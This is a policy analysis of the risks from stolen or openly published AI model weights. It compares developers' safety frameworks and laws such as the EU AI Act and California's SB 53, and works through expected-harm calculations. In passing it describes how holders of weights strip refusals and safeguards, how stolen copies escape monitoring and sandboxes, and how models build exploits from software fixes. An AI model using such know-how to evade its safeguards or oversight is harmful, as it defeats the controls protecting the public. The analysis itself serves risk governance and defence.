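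A cheaper open model can also add risk, even if it is no more capable. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker with a fixed budget could try about 45 times as many targets with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What are a few months worth?

If a similar open model follows six months after a theft, the stolen copy gives its holder something unique for only those six months, even though the copy lasts forever. In the invented three-year comparison, theft caused 32 expected days of exposure. It would account for only about 10 of those days if thieves always took the newest model and an open equivalent always appeared six months later.

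Whether those months matter depends on what defenders could have finished in them. Suppose defenders start work today, and a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months. The table shows how long attackers would have such a model before people are protected.

| Time to prepare a defence | If the weights are lost today | If only the rival publishes | Added by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | 3 months |
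| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 30 months | 6 months |

Losing one model's weights adds unprotected time equal to the lag before similar open models appear or the time needed to prepare defences, whichever is shorter. Keeping the weights safe prevents the whole unprotected period if defences are ready before those models appear, but only part of it if defences take longer, although each month may then be far more dangerous.

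Software is often in the first row. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the model and better techniques for directing such models and sorting their results. Still, even a one-month head start was clearly very valuable.

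A fix protects people only once they have installed it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it, because some users are slow to update. That precaution is getting weaker because models can identify a bug from its fix. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done the same with fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 per browser release.

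Four to seven months may therefore be plenty of time for a browser that updates itself but too little for a hospital with old equipment. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Medical defences take longer to develop than software fixes. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Eleven months was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Vaccine makers also usually need to know which virus they are targeting, whereas defenders can repair software before anyone attacks it. A six-month lead would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine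 against an engineered virus, but it might be long enough to get more DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

The table assumes that defenders start today in either case. If they would start only when a dangerous model became public, early publication would make the unprotected period begin sooner but not last longer. A secret theft would be worse, because the thief could use the model at once while defenders waited for the rival's release. This would add the full six months to the unprotected period, even if the defence were quick to prepare.

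Harm during those months can also be permanent. If a stolen model helps someone start a pandemic in March, the release of a similar model in September doesn't undo the deaths. The theft made less difference if the same attacker would otherwise have waited for the September model, but an assessor can't assume that, because the attacker might have given up or the police might have caught him by then.

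### If a rival will publish anyway

The two-period example gives a very different result if a rival is certain to release an equivalent model in the second period. This assumes that the other figures stay the same and that a second open model of the same kind adds neither benefit nor harm.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 | 4 | 8 |
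| Gated access now | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The second period is now worth 4 whatever the developer does, because an open model will be available either way. In the first period, release is worth 4 and gated access is worth 3. Waiting is therefore worth 7 in total, down from 12.3 in the original example, while immediate release is worth 8, so the developer should publish. If it waits, it may still learn that the model is dangerous, but it can't do anything useful with the information.

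A slightly higher chance of danger reverses this result. If the chance is 12% instead of 10%, open release is worth only 2.8 in the first period, and gated access is better again even though the rival is certain to publish.

The answer also depends on how certain the rival's release is. Suppose the developer learns during the first period that the model is dangerous and warns the rival, which then holds back with probability *w*. In the dangerous case, the second period is worth 3 if the rival holds back and −50 if it doesn't, a difference of 53. This case has a probability of 0.1, so waiting is worth 7 + 5.3*w*, which exceeds the 8 from publishing at once whenever *w* is above about 19%. To justify publishing at once, the developer would have to be at least about 81% sure that its rival would ignore good evidence of danger.

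The belief that someone else will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both may publish immediately even if neither is reckless, for a total value of 8. If each could trust the other to test first and act on the result, they could wait and get 12.3.

Rivals sometimes change their release plans. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, then published them. Moonshot went ahead with Kimi K3's release after two governments had reported that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. Governments can also influence these decisions. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models.

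A developer's actions can also affect how soon a rival catches up. Competitors can study published weights and train on a closed model's answers. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of open release that researchers with less money can build on existing systems. Rival developers can build on them too, so a developer who publishes because an equivalent model is only six months away may help a rival produce the next one sooner.

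### Small additions accumulate

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what people can already download. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each release looks acceptable.

Epoch AI's general scores show how this can happen. The table lists five open-weight models, each of which scored higher than the one before.

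| Model | Released | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

None of the four steps was larger than 3.6 points, but together they add up to 9.4, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores measure general ability rather than danger, and each has a wide margin of error. But an assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would have missed how large the total change was.

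Comparing a model only with its rivals can also hide harm. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can correctly say that its own release made no difference because the other model was available anyway. Yet attackers now have a dangerous model that they would not have if neither company had published.

A baseline taken from the leading closed models has a similar problem. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. As closed models improve, an open model that would have needed intensive testing in 2026 may qualify for lighter measures in 2027, although it is just as dangerous.

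Moving the baseline is reasonable when defences have also improved. If hospitals have fixed the flaws that a model can find, publishing that model does less harm than it would have a year earlier. Tse and colleagues allow for this by making their risk limits depend on how well society can withstand the harm. They also want developers to regularly review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different limit.

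To avoid overlooking risk that accumulates across releases and thefts, an assessor could compare each model with those available today to see how much its release or theft adds. The assessor could also compare it with the models available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2026, to see how far the total risk has risen and whether defences have kept up. Zhang cautions that shared baselines are often hard to establish, so developers would need to agree on the date and the tests before they knew whose model would compare badly.

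## How do safety frameworks and laws treat the loss?

A developer can do little once its weights are stolen or published, so the rules matter mainly for what they require beforehand. Most of these rules are promises that companies make in their own safety frameworks. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger protections if a model acquires them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on how people use a model, and eleven described measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights.

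The table compares the frameworks of four leading developers.

| Company | Before theft is possible | Before open release |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Recommends a security level for each dangerous ability | Google must judge that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| OpenAI | Requires "appropriate security controls" during development of a model it rates "High" | The same test as for any release: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
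| Anthropic | Sets safety goals and publishes estimates of risk | Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models |
| Meta | Sets security measures according to a risk rating made before it adds safeguards | Assesses open release as one of five kinds of deployment |

### Google's levels and exceptions

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is the most specific about theft. It recommends protecting weights because anyone who gets them may be able to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". The same risk applies to published weights. Google defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's abilities could contribute to severe harm without safeguards, and recommends a security level for each, based on RAND's scale.

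| Ability | Recommended level | Why Google doesn't recommend more |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with low or medium resources make weapons of mass destruction | 2+ | Those people are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Defenders can adapt after a theft |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | 2+ | The harm is slower and society can defend itself |
| Greatly speeding up AI research | 3 | The speed-up depends on more than the model |
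| Replacing any Google team that improves AI | 4 | Google accepts that this level may slow innovation |

Security Level 2+ is Google's own extension of RAND's SL2. It adds protection against insiders, whom SL2 isn't designed to stop, and against well-funded attackers who don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that looks for disloyal staff, and mock attacks by skilled testers. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended plain SL2 for these abilities, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

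Google's reasoning about weapons is incomplete because people who can't steal a model may still get it from someone who can. The security level should depend on who could steal the weights as well as on who would gain most from them. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that states might want the model but argues that stronger security would slow innovation too much, since defenders could respond to a theft. That argument is weaker where defenders respond slowly, as hospitals do.

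The levels are recommendations, and Google allows itself several exceptions. It can accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it finds that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". The exception for open release is logical, because a company doesn't need to guard a file it is about to publish. But Google doesn't explain how it would compare the benefits with the risks, or how sure it would have to be. The exception for matching other companies could also keep security low everywhere if each developer waited for the others to improve. Google says that its recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them.

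The GovAI reviewer calls version 3.1 of Google's safety framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement. Google doesn't name the people who make each decision, explain who can block a release, or commit to outside review at any particular point.

### OpenAI and "irremediable" harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens a new one. METR quotes the rule that High models need security controls during development, which is sensible because weights can be stolen before launch. For Critical models, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the other risks during development, but an early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company hadn't yet specified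 those safeguards.

In 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it announced stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to place these controls on RAND's security scale.

According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the framework also requires a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either "instantaneous or irremediable" before OpenAI tracks it. The last criterion applies to the final harm, such as deaths in a pandemic, and not to the loss of control over the weights that might lead to it. It helps OpenAI choose which dangers to test for, but doesn't make a theft count for more than a jailbreak that causes the same deaths.

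The criterion may also give different answers for closed and open models. Suppose a model is very good at running long propaganda campaigns. On a closed service, OpenAI could notice a campaign and close the accounts, so the harm looks remediable. If the weights were public, OpenAI couldn't stop it. A danger that a company reasonably leaves out for its closed models may therefore belong on the list for an open one. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a copy of the same post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this criterion is the only technical reason the framework gives for leaving out persuasion, and credits Meta with proposing the criterion first.

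"Irremediable" seems to remain a criterion for now, but it may not last. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 18 August 2026) and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. No replacement appears to have come out by mid-November, and OpenAI was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated a new hacking model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

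Much of OpenAI's recent safety work would not apply to a stolen copy of a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or alert staff. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. This is a good defence against a model that misbehaves on OpenAI's machines, but a stolen copy would run without OpenAI's monitoring or its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running models).

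### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with what the company called if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and "the theft of model weights", according to its account of the policy's third version.

In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans to protect the weights of such models. Staff would get only temporary access, which more than one person would have to authorise, and security teams would plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic (2026) still lists these plans on its policy page and describes them as non-binding.

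The page also shows how easily a company can change its own requirements. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it revised a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change may have been realistic, but it let Anthropic meet the standard without stopping a kind of thief many security experts worry about.

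Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes roadmaps with safety goals, and Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. The latest update on the page, version 3.3, took effect on 26 May.

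A risk report can be more informative than a security level because it can show how much danger remains after the company has taken its precautions. It can also be less strict, because a company can publish a worrying estimate and still keep its promise, whereas failing to reach a promised security level clearly breaks one.

### Meta's test before safeguards

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies both to models that Meta keeps private and to those it publishes. Meta usually tests a model before adding safety measures and uses the result to choose a risk rating. That rating determines the security measures Meta must take before it can consider deploying the model. Meta then assesses the risk again with the safeguards in place. If it intends to publish the weights, Meta should give little credit in this second assessment to filters or refusals that a user can remove.

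In METR's copy of the earlier version, the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that a model was below the threshold if a rival's model offered the same help. In version 2, they depend on whether the model would "substantially contribute", which makes that argument harder. But in the earlier version, Meta also said it would "stop development" if it couldn't reduce a critical risk. The corresponding sentence in version 2 omits those words and refers only to a table of measures.

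Meta promises to publish a report on each major release and to update it promptly if a closed model becomes open. This is likely to happen soon, since Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta commits to publishing its reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so outsiders may not see one before they can download the weights.

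According to Verdict, Meta says it assessed the smaller Muse Glimmer, which it published in August, for open-weight release in all relevant categories. Meta trained Glimmer partly to imitate the closed Muse Spark, so some of Spark's abilities had already become public through Glimmer.

### A framework written for open weights

Companies wrote most safety frameworks assuming they would keep control of their models. Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote theirs for models whose weights are published. They adapted it from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For moderately risky models, that earlier framework relied on checking customers, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people use the model, none of which a developer can do after publishing the weights.

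Tse and colleagues mainly lower the level of ability that counts as too dangerous when a model is to be published. They reason that customer checks and monitoring reduce some of the danger on a closed service. For example, a company might run a model on a closed service if it scored below 70 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biology, but publish it only if it scored below 50. These numbers are invented, as Tse and colleagues give none.

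A published model is also available to every kind of user at once. Tse and colleagues describe four: ordinary users who copy jailbreaks from the internet, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organisations with resources like the developer's. These groups can help each other. For example, a professional team may remove the model's refusals and post the result for ordinary users to download.

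A developer sets the limit by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society could withstand. A model crosses the limit when the first three factors together could cause more harm than society could withstand. The limit for biology could be higher, for example, if most DNA suppliers screened their orders.

Tse and colleagues also want developers to test the model an attacker could make from the published one. Developers would retrain the model for harmful purposes, edit its weights, combine it with other models and try other known ways to defeat its safeguards. Outside auditors would get the weights, since they can't try most of these attacks through a controlled service. Developers would test again after any important change to the training, tools or release plan.

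A developer that sets a lower limit for published models and also tests a version with its refusals removed may partly count the same danger twice, because both steps can allow for users removing refusals. Some reduction in the limit still makes sense, because more people can use a published model and nobody monitors them. The developer could avoid the overlap by testing the altered model and lowering the limit only to account for the wider access and lack of monitoring.

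The results place a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that users have altered | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Release in stages, give vetted researchers access, or offer a closed service while evaluating publication |
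| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because a staged release may begin with a closed service and end with published weights, which removes the protections that made the risk tolerable. Requiring a model to reach the green zone before anyone could download it would be safer, but the framework's table doesn't clearly include that requirement. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by hosting platforms and the rest of society.

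Tse and colleagues recommend that developers make a "holistic judgment" rather than test each consideration separately, and they expect different organisations to reach different conclusions about the same model. Honest developers could therefore put it in different zones, and a careless one could defend almost any choice. The framework also ties the limit to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights reach every country at once, so a limit that suits a country with well-protected hospitals may be too high for its neighbours.

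They leave out the danger that an AI system might escape human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

### What the laws require

Few laws try to prevent the loss of weights. Most require companies to write down their precautions or to report what went wrong.

| Rule | Status | Does it prevent loss? | Does it require a report? |
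|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force | It requires adequate security against theft, but doesn't ban publication | Yes, including for theft |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Indirectly, through the company's own published framework | Yes, but for theft only if someone is hurt |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Indirectly, as in California | Yes, within 72 hours of a serious incident |
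| NIST's guidance on misuse | Draft advice | It recommends precautions | No |
| US export rule on weights | Abandoned in May 2025 | It would have restricted transfers abroad, but not publication | No longer applies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | It may reveal dangers before release | No general duty |

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must assess serious risks, report serious incidents, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the machines that hold it. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights.

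The Code of Practice explains how companies can comply, though they don't have to sign it. Signatories promise to protect weights from theft until they publish or delete them. They must also report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about it. The promise to protect weights doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk, and it will cover more closed models as open ones improve.

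Under the Code, signatories must also set levels of risk "defined in terms of model capabilities" (quoted from METR's extract) and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they go ahead. A developer could therefore have to cancel a publication, but only if it judged the risk too high in its own assessment.

Tse and colleagues point out that a person who substantially changes a model can become its legal provider in the EU, with duties for the altered version. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule doesn't cover one of the most dangerous changes, and criminals would ignore it even if it did.

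California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a level of security. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a leading model and used it without killing or injuring anyone, that part of the law would not require the developer to report the theft, even if it found out the next day.

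New York's original bill, which legislators passed in June 2025, was stricter about reporting. It required developers to report theft or accidental release of weights if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

Some companies now write a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one on 28 May for the California law and the EU Code. It still bases its practices on the Preparedness Framework, and some of them go beyond what the law requires. The GovAI reviewer notes that Anthropic has also written a separate document, and the reviewer considers the separation unnecessary. The separation could also weaken the law, because regulators may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

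NIST, the American standards institute, revised its draft guidance on misuse in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and recommends that developers assess the risk of theft and match their security to it. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, similarly calls on developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify forbidden uses, according to Tse and colleagues.

### Export controls and voluntary review

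In January 2025 the Biden administration published the first American export control on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the model was weaker than the best open one. Published weights were exempt, so a developer might have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign company but could have published the same weights without one.

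The government exempted published weights because officials can't recall a published file and because American export law generally doesn't cover published information. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

The government still used export powers for its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a letter from five senators in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls completely on 30 June after private negotiations. The senators asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and "remediable vulnerabilities" from abilities that create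 an unacceptable risk.

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of leading models before release. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently excludes open weight models". If so, it skips the releases for which an early warning is most valuable. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, adds that the review is voluntary only in name, because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls or other intervention.

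Opponents of including open models argue that reviewing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. That isn't very convincing, because a closed model's developer can supervise fine-tuning and close suspicious accounts. A better reply is that reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards and judge whether that version is safe enough to publish.

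MacCarthy also wants the government to ban open models that fail a review. He compares this to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals evade it. A ban could reach hosting sites and cloud companies but not the copies people already have, so it would work much better before publication than afterwards. He accepts that companies and customers outside American jurisdiction are a serious problem, and hopes cooperation with China can reduce it.

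### Four ways to weigh the loss

Companies and regulators can account for the loss of weights in at least four ways, which can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a hypothetical model is safe behind filters but dangerous without them. Over its useful life, it would cause 1 unit of expected harm on its developer's service, 20 if one group stole the weights and didn't share them, and 100 if anyone could download them. The developer accepts up to 5 units of expected harm. The chance of theft is 2%, and for simplicity any theft happens at the start. Without safeguards, the model scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology capabilities. The limit is 70 for a closed service and 50 for publication.

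| Method | Run it as a closed service? | Publish it? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security requirement | Yes, if security reaches the required level | Needs a separate decision | Reaching a level doesn't show how much risk remains |
| Stricter threshold for release | Yes, since 60 is below 70 | No, since 60 is above 50 | It ignores theft |
| Assume the safeguards are gone | No | No | It treats an unlikely theft as certain |
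| One combined estimate | Yes, with a total of about 1.4 | No, with a total of 100 | Nobody knows the chance of theft |

**A separate security requirement** is Google's main method. The company checks its filters and its protection of the weights separately, and the hypothetical model can go on sale if both are good enough. The method is simple to audit and gives engineers a clear target. But a developer can meet the target and still not know whether the chance of theft is 0.1% or 10%. If the required level stops criminals but not states, a company passes whether no state is interested in it or three are attacking it. The requirement also offers no protection once the developer decides to publish the weights.

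Tse and colleagues set **a stricter threshold for release** than for a closed service. Their hypothetical model can be offered as a closed service but not published, which seems sensible. However, the 20-point gap between the limits is hard to justify, and raising the lower limit from 50 to 65 would allow publication. Theft is the larger problem. The model only had to pass the easier test because its developer planned to keep the weights, but a thief would have a model that had failed the test for publication. The method also needs a security requirement.

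**Assuming that the safeguards are gone** means judging every model by what someone hostile could do with its weights. Meta partly does this by rating models before adding safeguards, although it takes the safeguards into account later. The assumption is close to the truth for published weights, and it is the right basis for deciding whether to publish. It is far too strict for a closed service because it ignores working filters and well-protected weights. The invented model would stay off the market even if the chance of theft were one in a million. Developers following this rule would also have little reason to improve their filters, since better ones could never change the result.

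One estimate combines the harm expected while the developer holds the weights with the harm expected if they are stolen, weighting each by its probability. With a 2% chance of theft, the expected harm from the closed service is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or about 1.4 units, well below the limit of 5. If the thief would publish the weights, the total is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100, or about 3 units, which is still acceptable. Publication by the developer would cause 100 units of harm, so the developer keeps the weights. The method accounts for both filters and security, and shows which of them most needs improvement.

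Its weakness is the theft rate. The public record can't rule out a 10% chance of theft, even for a single year. At that rate, the total is 2.9 units if the copy stays secret and 10.9 if the thief publishes it, so the developer would launch the model in the first case and withhold it in the second. A company that wanted to launch could choose the lower figure, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

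Among the four companies' promises, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a combined estimate, and an outside reviewer could challenge their numbers. For a closed model, the best approach is probably to require a minimum level of security and then publish the combined estimate for several theft rates. If the decision changes within the plausible range of theft rates, as it does here, the developer should improve its security before launch rather than argue for a rate that supports launching. A developer that plans to publish the weights can skip the theft rate and test the model without its safeguards.

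Better reporting would make the combined estimate more useful. If a law required developers to report every theft of weights to a regulator, even when no one was hurt, assessors would gradually learn how often developers detect thefts. They still couldn't count thefts that nobody noticed, but they would no longer have to guess how many detected thefts companies had kept quiet.
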